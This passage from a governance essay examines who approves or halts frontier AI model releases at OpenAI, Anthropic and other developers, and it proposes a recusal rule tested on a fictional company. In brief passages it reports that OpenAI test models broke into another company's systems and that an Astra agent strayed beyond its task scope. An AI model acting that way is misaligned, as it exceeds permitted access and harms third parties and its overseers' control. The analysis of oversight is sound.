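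The framework lets the chief executive designate someone else to decide, which is the closest it comes to recusal. Altman could hand over the decision on a model he had promised to the public. However, nothing requires him to, and he would choose his own substitute, who would probably work for him. The earlier evidence on Boeing and NASA suggests that such a person would find it hard to refuse him.

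The board may reverse a bad decision by the chief executive or order a different course. The SSC can review his decisions and demand reports from him. These powers matter most before launch, because a company can withdraw a model but can't undo what people have already done with it.

### Rules written before Astra

This version of the framework was still in force in September 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the framework was 17 months old and did not reflect the company's new structure. For example, it refers to a single board, but OpenAI now has two. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year. OpenAI (2026) still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach in a separate document on legal compliance, published in May 2026.

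The framework's age became a practical problem with Astra. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It had not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient for such a model, and the framework called for halting further development until OpenAI did so. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical under the same framework and described the safeguards in its announcements about the model.

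Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising these measures as needed instead of applying an existing standard. I think the objection is fair, and it bears on conflicts of interest. If a company writes the standard while preparing a model for release, the people who want that model released can influence what it has to pass. A standard written a year earlier would at least have come from people who did not know which model it would be applied to.

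OpenAI acknowledged the gap. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave some early guidelines for the safety documents the company wants before major training runs continue, and said a framework for those documents was still in progress. The revised release framework would be an obvious place to settle who decides on a release when the chief executive championed the model.

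### The agreement with California's attorney general

OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. It is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan, and each agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains four that affect releases:

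- On safety and security, the company's directors and the SSC may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The SSC belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
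- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

The SSC can halt a model that is within the thresholds, so an executive who championed the model can't settle whether it should be released just by showing that it passed its tests. The directors can still question whether those tests were the right ones.

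The approval right is harder to assess. If the SSC has to approve every major release, a model waits until the directors have looked at it, but if the SSC can only object, a busy or badly informed committee lets the model through by doing nothing. The agreement's wording suggests the committee has to approve, and it describes the right as a continuation of existing practice. But OpenAI has not published the contract, and Not For Private Gain notes that the company also hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

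The rule about considering only the mission addresses financial motives, but does much less about a champion's pride in the model or belief in its value. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. An executive who championed a model can sincerely argue that releasing it sooner would serve that mission by helping doctors or giving defenders better tools against hackers. The rule forbids her to mention the share price but allows her other arguments for release.

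The agreement also requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on where their duties lie. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Training can clarify which duty comes first, but it probably won't make directors forget what a delay would cost the company, since warnings about bias achieved little in the bargaining experiments.

California's attorney general has some oversight of these arrangements. Senior people from the company must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The agreement does not provide for regular meetings with the SSC, which seems an odd omission given how much depends on that committee. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but it does not need the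 attorney general's consent. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same commitments. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. A public official therefore has standing to speak for people whom a dangerous model might harm and who have no representative in the company's own review.

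### Directors who sit on both boards

The agreement keeps only the SSC's chair, Kolter, off the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain, every other Foundation director was also a director of the company until September 2026. They included Altman; Taylor, who chairs both boards; and David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both in July. The SSC's members come from the Foundation's board, so until then all of them except Kolter also helped direct the company whose releases the committee could stop.

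This overlap does not disqualify them the way leading a model's training would. Under Delaware law, the special committees that review conflicted deals are also made up of the company's own directors, who must have no stake in the deal. But directors who have approved a company's strategy and budget, and have heard for months about the model meant to justify them, may have come to share the hopes of the executive who championed it.

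Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Vélez and Vince run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have similar interests, such as running a company that buys from OpenAI or investing in the sector. The agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the board itself decides who is independent. Running a customer company doesn't make a director the champion of a model, but she may still be waiting for the next one, and a Foundation director in that position would have a say in whether to reverse its release.

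Even a director who sits only on the Foundation's board oversees a charity with a large stake in the company. Not For Private Gain values the stake at close to $200 billion, and the Foundation's grants depend on it. If halting a release lowered the company's value, the Foundation would have less to spend on curing diseases, one of its stated aims. A university that owns part of a drug company has a similar conflict, and recusing individual board members does not solve it in either case.

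OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain asks the company to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive the sale. Being publicly traded would also make any delay to a release more visible, because the share price would react within minutes.

### Two formal delays

In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said that the SSC deals with the whole range of safety and security issues, not only existential ones. The committee could halt the release of a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, or of a chatbot so badly designed that it damages people's mental health.

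The best evidence that the committee uses this power is Kolter's trial testimony on 12 May 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused Altman and others of letting the business overshadow the charity's mission. In the part of the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

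His mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee routinely looks at models before launch, which fits a right of approval better than an emergency veto. He testified under oath about events he took part in, so I see no reason to doubt that the delays happened. But there is no public account of when or why the committee asked for them, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever stopped something that Altman badly wanted. The absence of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asked for delays only when the company was ready to accept them.

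Evidence of an active safety committee was also useful to OpenAI's side of the case. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he planned to appeal. The dispute was over OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict is weak evidence of how well the committee works.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model after finding that the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). This decision alone does not show that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) intervened, because a chief executive can also withhold a model.

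### Whether the committee can find things out

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. It said the SSC would oversee its investigation. That is better than leaving the inquiry to the executives whose staff ran the tests, but the SSC was already responsible for overseeing OpenAI's safety practices when they failed. Not For Private Gain says it is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about earlier problems. If someone had, the committee would now be overseeing an inquiry into its own response, which is the situation the US Supreme Court distinguished from the Wisconsin medical board's. In August, METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations that had not been responsible for supervising OpenAI, published a brief investigation of their own.

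The SSC's members are part-time directors, so they depend on other people to find problems. Under the agreement with California, the company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes. Such staff may exist without having been announced, but if they don't, the SSC learns about a model mainly from the company that wants to release it.

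At the Musk trial, Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain reads this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the Foundation's oversight role. A kinder reading is that he was only answering a question about research staff. Either way, the chair of both boards described safety as the company's job, and a committee that shared that view would be slow to hire its own experts.

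OpenAI reportedly merged its research and safety teams under one executive in July 2026, which makes it more important where the committee gets its information. The heads of preparedness and safety systems both sat on the original SSC. Constantin describes a dispute over whether the preparedness team still exists, but for a release review, that matters less than who its testers report to.

The merger also affects the SAG, which under the *Preparedness Framework* oversees the whole process with the leader of the safety organisation. If that leader also runs research, someone likely to have championed the model helps supervise its review. An SSC that hears only from the merged organisation would have trouble noticing if that organisation's testers had stopped testing too soon.

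### What Paul Christiano is recusing himself from

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, including their implications for national security.

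A footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement says that he will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". This applies to his government job as a senior technical adviser, the role the footnote names at the start. He is stepping aside from the government's work on OpenAI and from its testing of every company's models. He can still take part fully on the SSC, since his appointment would be pointless if he had to sit out OpenAI's own safety decisions.

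The scope of this recusal is sensible. A director of OpenAI should not help the government judge models from OpenAI or its competitors, since a harsh finding about a competitor's model could help OpenAI. In the studies of drug panels, ties to a competitor were also associated with members' votes. The recusal does deprive the government of an expert evaluator for the work he knows best.

Christiano's appointment gives the SSC a second AI researcher and a second member with no seat on the company's board, though he is a non-voting observer there. OpenAI had promised Delaware and California a second such director by late October 2026. Delaware's version requires two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board, and his appointment meets that requirement. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. On a strict reading, "current" could mean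 someone who was already a director in 2025, but I doubt the attorney general would object to a newcomer with more relevant expertise.

Christiano's published views raise the question of whether he has prejudged matters that will come before him. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He adds that these figures are subjective and that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

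Under the standard that the courts applied to trade commissioners, this general view does not disqualify Christiano, since he has not promised to block a particular model. His years at OpenAI are a weaker tie than they look, since he left in 2021. But he helped develop a widely used method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers, so he might have a personal stake if a model's safety case rested mainly on that method. He thinks outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify, which is a good way to judge the SSC too.

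### Exclusion without recusal

Altman does not sit on the SSC, the committee that can stop a release. His absence is a standing separation of roles rather than a recusal, and it applies only to that committee. The *Preparedness Framework* describes no situation in which he must let someone else approve a release.

OpenAI's board has used something closer to recusal for a financial conflict. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* describes testimony by Shivon Zilis, a former director, about a proposal to buy a large amount of energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company. Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, had a financial interest in Helion. They disclosed it to the board and did not vote, which was abstention rather than recusal unless they also left the discussion. Zilis still thought the deal was a strange one for OpenAI to consider.

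OpenAI has agreed with California to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but it has not disclosed their details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the policies cover an executive whose only stake in a model is that she championed it, which is harder to recognise than a stake in a fusion company.

The separation may also be easier to undo than it appears. The agreement with California bars only the SSC's chair from the company's board. The other members may be company directors, and the agreement doesn't prevent one of them from being the chief executive. Altman left the committee because the board accepted a recommendation in 2024, and a later board could put him back. Under the agreement's wording, the board would have to warn the attorney general only if it also materially changed the committee's authority.

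## Who can approve or stop a release at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

At OpenAI the chief executive can approve a release alone, although a committee of directors can stop it. At Anthropic the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the company has assessed its models' risks adequately and what it may release as a result. This rule is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which the company still listed as current on 2 December.

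| Who | Part in the decision | Conflict-of-interest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and RSO | Decide together | None in the policy |
| Board of directors | Learns of the decision afterwards, but must approve some reports | None in the policy |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Same as the board; also approves the choice of outside reviewers | Trustees are meant to have no financial stake |
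| Outside reviewers | Comment in public | No financial interest and no close personal ties |

The strictest conflict rule applies to the outside reviewers, who cannot block a release. The policy has no such rule for the two people who decide. It doesn't require either of them to step aside from a model they championed, and it names no substitute. It also doesn't specify whether one could decide alone if the other withdrew, or what happens if they disagree.

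### The second signature

Requiring a second person's signature is useful if that person is free to refuse. On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has a lot of authority. According to the company, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, ensures safety work has enough resources, receives reports of possible violations, and makes the "judgment calls" on what the policy means.

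Sam McCandlish, the first RSO, and Jared Kaplan, who succeeded him in October 2024, both co-founded the company. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) lists Kaplan as co-founder and chief science officer. A chief science officer will probably have helped to shape the models that come up for approval. Leading a model's training is one of the stronger signs that someone championed it, so the RSO may need to step aside as often as the chief executive does.

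The founders also have a great deal of money at stake. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Amodei reportedly owned about 2% of the company before the sale, which would be worth about $30 billion at that valuation. The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) describes all seven co-founders as multibillionaires.

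Many Anthropic employees own shares in the company, but the founders also have a history together. To stop a release, Kaplan would have to tell a fellow founder that the company's next product was too dangerous to sell. The court that refused to let two Stanford professors clear Oracle's directors was worried about ties of this kind, which can make it awkward to oppose a colleague even when nobody's job is at risk.

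There is a good argument for having a senior founder as the RSO. A junior safety officer could be overruled, denied staff or dismissed, as the evidence from Boeing and NASA suggests. A co-founder is much harder to treat this way and understands the technology. Anthropic has in effect chosen a reviewer with high standing over one who is independent of the project. It could have both by giving a less senior officer a fixed term and the board's protection.

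### When the board and the trust must approve

Ordinarily, the chief executive and the RSO make the decision, then promptly send it to the board and the LTBT with the Risk Report and the internal criticism of that report. The directors and trustees can object, but the policy doesn't require the decision to wait for them.

The exception concerns marginal risk, Anthropic's term for the risk its models add to what other developers' models already create. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but want to go ahead partly because stopping would achieve little while competitors continued. If that argument plays a major role, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. In the report, Anthropic must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done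 to warn the public and encourage regulation.

It makes sense to require more approval here. An executive who wants to release a model can nearly always argue that a rival is about to release something similar, and this is hard to refute because nobody knows exactly what rivals have. The weakness is that someone has to decide whether the argument played a "major role", and the RSO interprets the policy. The RSO is also one of the two people whose decision would go to the board, and so can influence whether their own decision is reviewed.

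Approval by the board and the trust applies to Anthropic's Risk Reports. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, but the policy sets out no procedure for approving it.

Amodei is also a director, so if a report goes to the board, he could vote for something he has already approved as chief executive. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge should not have taken part in a case in which he had made a critical decision as a prosecutor. Anthropic could avoid the problem by having Amodei answer the other directors' questions and then leave before the vote.

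The LTBT is more detached. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, the trust's members are supposed to be financially disinterested and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders control the other seats through a company they own, which has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters. Anthropic therefore counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which do not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors.

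The trust's power has limits too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. In 2026 one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The trust usually has five members, but reportedly had only three after he left. Nothing suggests that he had been lenient with the company. But a trustee who might one day want a job there has a reason not to annoy its executives, and banning such moves for a year or two would remove that reason.

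### Choosing the outside reviewers

Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers would make a good model for the people who decide on releases. The rules bar financial interests and close personal ties for everyone who conducts the review and everyone above them in their organisation's reporting chain. The organisation itself may not have a financial interest either. Its income and reputation should not depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies, since it might then write what those clients want to read.

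Anthropic must consult its board about the choice of reviewer and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). This addresses a problem seen with medical ethics boards, where researchers could look for a lenient one. The trust gained the power to approve reviewers in April 2026, along with the power to demand an outside review of any Risk Report.

Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the company's conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each determine that the public version leaves out that much, so a reluctant executive can't prevent that determination by disagreeing with the others.

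The first condition is harder to apply. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic could conclude this because models can replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or because it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly due largely to automation.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a technical document dated the day before, the company said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, because one is about the company's research and the other about a single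 model. But the policy requires an outside review when a model crosses the threshold, and it is unclear whether an expectation about future models is enough. This is another judgement call for the RSO, though the LTBT could settle the matter by asking for a review.

Even a mandatory review may come too late to affect a release. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the RSO have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

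### A review that disagreed

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR had a private version of the August 2026 Risk Report and extensive unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

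The disagreement suggests that outsiders with good access may interpret the same material differently from the company. It doesn't show that Anthropic was biased, since METR said only that the threshold might have been crossed, and the two agreed on the more important question of how dangerous the models were. The review came out almost four months after the date it covered, so it could inform later decisions but not the original one.

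Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. This is a reasonable compromise because a company has secrets to protect, and METR can still tell readers when something important is missing.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the LTBT had not asked for an outside review of the August report, and wanted it to ask for one next time. A power to demand reviews protects the public only if the trustees use it, and part-time trustees may hesitate to start an argument with the company's management. It would be simpler to require an outside review whenever the chief executive or the RSO had championed a model in the report.

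### Complaints about the officer

Employees who think the company has broken its policy can report it, anonymously if they wish. They can send the report to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company must protect the employee from retaliation and tell the board about reports every quarter, whether or not it finds them justified.

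This is the closest thing to a recusal rule in Anthropic's policy, but it only adds a recipient for complaints about the RSO and doesn't bar the RSO from the investigation. The board member doesn't have to be independent either. Dario Amodei would qualify, even though he makes release decisions jointly with the RSO. So would his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the board's chair, who received these complaints for the board under an earlier version of the arrangement. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive. A director chosen by the LTBT would be a better recipient for both kinds of complaint.

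Anthropic's employees also get more information than employees at many companies. At least 200 of them receive each Risk Report without redactions, and staff with ordinary clearance get a version with very few, so many colleagues could see if the chief executive and the RSO approved a weak report. About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside firm to check whether it followed its main procedures. The firm does not assess whether the decisions were right, so it could not object to a champion approving her own model while the policy allows it.

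### When a champion stops a release

A chief executive's personal commitment can also work against a release. On 30 November 2026 Amodei paused the general release of Anthropic's new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the technology, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The announcement came eleven days after the share sale, when a delay could cost the company's new stockholders money. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

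The pause is another reason to apply recusal only to approvals, since a champion who stops her own project is acting against her interest in it. Ending a pause, however, means approving a release, and the chief executive would be doing so after months of commercial pressure. Under the current policy, Amodei and the RSO could make that decision themselves unless their case depended on marginal risk.

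Who decides matters more now than it did under Anthropic's first policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause if a model reached the next level of danger before adequate protections were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of that commitment with plans, public goals and reports. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. A general weighing of risks and benefits leaves more room for a champion's optimism than a fixed commitment does.

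### The other large developers

Anthropic at least names its deciders. The frameworks that other developers published in 2025 were mostly vaguer:

- Google DeepMind allowed a model that had reached one of its danger thresholds to go on general release only after an internal governance body had accepted the safety case, a structured argument that the model's risk is acceptable.
- Microsoft left the final decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or to people they delegated.
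- Meta gave it to a leadership team that could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.
- Amazon reported worrying test results to the senior vice-president of the team that had developed the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then decided whether to go ahead.
- xAI planned to give each main category of risk an "owner" on its staff.

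None of these documents required an executive to withdraw because she had championed the model. Microsoft's arrangement was the most promising, because executives who run a governance programme are less likely to have promised a product to customers. Under Amazon's, the head of the team that built the model, who had probably championed it, was among the first to receive the bad news. She needs to know about the problem so that her team can fix it, but she should not be one of the leaders who judge whether it has been fixed.

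Developers often revise these policies, so any of the arrangements described here may have changed. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### Scoring twelve developers

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

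The table compares the median in each area with what a developer would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

Governance has by far the largest gap. Most parts of a good system already exist at one developer or another, but no developer has them all. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI's risks still have to be invented. If so, a developer can't reject a recusal rule on the grounds that the science isn't ready.

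Independent oversight was especially weak. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its RSO, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati developer G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, in which a separate team checks whether the company follows its own rules. Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers left it unclear who could make or veto the final decision. A recusal rule can't work at those companies until they settle this, because it would be unclear who should step aside.

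The scores rate written commitments, which may be stricter or weaker than a company's actual reviews. The researchers also had to use judgement in scoring, and they looked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality. Anthropic's 75% reflects a well-described post, but either an independent officer or a co-founder who leads the company's science could hold it. The assessment also came before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

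### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers whose general-purpose models could pose systemic risks, meaning serious harm on a large scale. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

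The code's eighth safety commitment is about who is responsible for what. It distinguishes four jobs:

1. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
2. Senior executives own the risks. The code's examples are the heads of research and product.
3. At least one other executive supports and monitors that work, and may not also run research or product development.
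4. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the whole process is adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

The third job comes close to achieving the aim of a recusal rule because it permanently separates roles. An RSO who also directed research could not hold it. However, the code does not give the monitoring executive the final decision on a release, and it lets the people who build a model be responsible for its risks. It also calls for companies to give staff who assess risks enough independence to reach unbiased conclusions, but does not specify how.

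Under the code, developers must generally also have independent outsiders test a model. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they cannot find qualified testers. The testers supply evidence, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not require them to get an independent audit before release.

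SB 53 requires large developers to let employees report serious dangers anonymously and to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Anthropic's policy has no such exception for its chief executive or RSO.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it depends largely on developers publishing frameworks and reporting incidents. Neither law requires an executive to step aside from the review of a model she championed, nor does the European code.

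OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 shows how much freedom this leaves. The document explains how OpenAI complies with such laws, but it still relies on the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive or a designee accepts the risk. OpenAI evidently believes it can comply while a model's champion makes the decision, with the separate Safety and Security Committee (SSC) able to intervene.

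A developer could still use California's law to make a recusal rule binding. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer's framework said that executives may not approve the release of models they championed, breaking that rule could be illegal. The fine is tiny for a company worth $1.5 trillion, but the embarrassment of a public finding that he had broken the rule might deter its chief executive. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a precise rule is much easier to break than a promise to manage conflicts "as appropriate".

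## A recusal rule for model release decisions, worked through

The large developers' published policies do not require executives to step aside from reviews of models they championed. The rule below is new, but parts of it come from courts, company boards and medical ethics boards. The case used to test it is hypothetical.

Ostrel is an imaginary AI developer with 800 employees, all of whom own shares. It is about to review a model called Kite. In March the chief executive told customers that Kite would be available on 1 October. The research head led Kite's training and sits on the five-member panel that reviews every model. The other four members run testing, security, legal affairs and public policy. Until now the panel has advised and the chief executive has made the release decisions.

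### The rule

1. An executive steps aside from a model's review and release if she led its training, promised its release date, will receive a payment when it launches, or both started the project and controls its budget. Owning ordinary company shares is not enough.
2. Everyone who might review or approve the model declares these ties in writing when the project starts, and again before the review.
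3. A company officer checks the declarations against project records, speeches and pay contracts. An independent director then rules on who must step aside.
4. A champion who steps aside gives the reviewers a written case and answers their questions in writing.
5. She does not attend their discussion, vote, or talk privately about the decision with anyone who takes part in it.
6. Before training ends, the board names two alternates for each reviewer and a substitute for the chief executive.
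7. A release needs three approvals from the five-seat panel and then the approval of the final decider. The number does not fall if a seat is empty.
8. If the panel or the final decider has not approved the model by the deadline, the company does not release it. The company may ask again only with new evidence or changed safeguards.
9. The final decider writes down her reasons before the release. The company publishes a summary that names her and everyone who stepped aside.
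10. Any executive, including a champion, may restrict or withdraw the model at once. The final decider and two reviewers may approve an urgent fix to a model already in use, and the full panel reviews the fix within 14 days.

### Who steps aside at Ostrel

If owning shares required recusal, all 800 employees would have to step aside, leaving no one on staff to replace them. The company would then have to bring them back under some version of the rule of necessity, and the same people would make the decision.

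The shares still matter. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which employees could act dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and suggests that a launch or a rise in the company's value might be such a reward. Ostrel can only dilute that incentive by bringing in outsiders. A founder who owns a tenth of the company has far more at stake than an engineer with a few hundred shares. But the founder's stake affects every model, so a permanent separation of roles suits it better than recusal from one review.

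The other ties are easy to establish. A video of the March event shows the chief executive making the promise, and project records show that the research head led the training. The independent director rules that both must step aside. The research head's first alternate, her deputy, can't replace her because he chose which dangerous material to filter out of Kite's training data and would be judging his own work. Her seat goes to the second alternate, an engineer who led work on an earlier model and had no part in Kite.

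This assumes that the board already controls the reviewers' pay, budgets and job security, since otherwise the two executives could influence the vote from outside the room. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition. Before each major decision, someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on its approval should challenge it. No Ostrel employee quite qualifies, because everyone's shares could gain from a launch. The company could reserve a seat on the panel for an outsider, or at least stop giving reviewers new shares during their terms.

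### What the research head may still contribute

The research head knows more about Kite than anyone on the panel. Under the rule, she can share what she knows but can't vote. Medical ethics boards treat investigators the same way.

Her written case must include the main safety decisions she made during training, as well as the reasons for releasing Kite. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and they want records of the earlier ones, such as which incidents to class as minor. Recusal comes too late to affect those decisions, but the panel can at least see who made them. She also lists the strongest reasons against release, because a similar exercise helped the negotiators in the bargaining experiments.

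Suppose one test suggests that Kite gives novices dangerous help with biological weapons. The research head replies that the automated grader mistook some refusals for help, and she lists 40 answers she thinks it misjudged. Staff who do not work for her regrade all the answers. They agree with her about 31 of the 40, which lowers the score but leaves it slightly above the danger threshold. The panel has learned about a real fault in the test without relying on her opinion that Kite is safe.

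### The decision

The heads of security and policy vote to release Kite, but the heads of testing and legal affairs and the replacement engineer vote against it. With only two approvals, Kite is not released. Under the old procedure, the research head would probably have supplied the third approval, and the chief executive, who had a promise to keep, would have made the final decision.

Engineers spend the next two weeks strengthening the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The panel then votes four to one in favour. The chief executive's substitute, an independent director who has followed Kite since its training began, approves the release on 20 October. She could have overruled the panel's approval, but not a rejection.

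The rule has delayed Ostrel by 19 days and caused it some embarrassment in front of its customers, and the company cannot tell whether the rule prevented any harm.

Ostrel's public summary names the director who approved Kite and the two executives who stepped aside, and gives the reason for each recusal. It reports the result of both votes and what changed between them, but not how each member voted. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also leave objectors' names out of the public summary, so that a junior employee can say no without suffering for it, but they would name anyone who overrides a warning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks already require companies to explain in a model report why they went ahead with a release, so a company that follows those rules would mainly be adding the names.

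The record also protects the director, who might otherwise refuse everything for fear of blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues want any later inquiry to judge the decision rather than its outcome, by asking whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Otherwise, they warn, decision-makers will behave like a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate down by turning away the sickest.

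A week after the launch, users find a way around the new filter. The chief executive may cut off access immediately, but restoring it would count as a release, so that decision belongs to the director.

### How often one seat would matter

Kite's first vote turned on the research head's seat. Some simple arithmetic shows how often that could happen.

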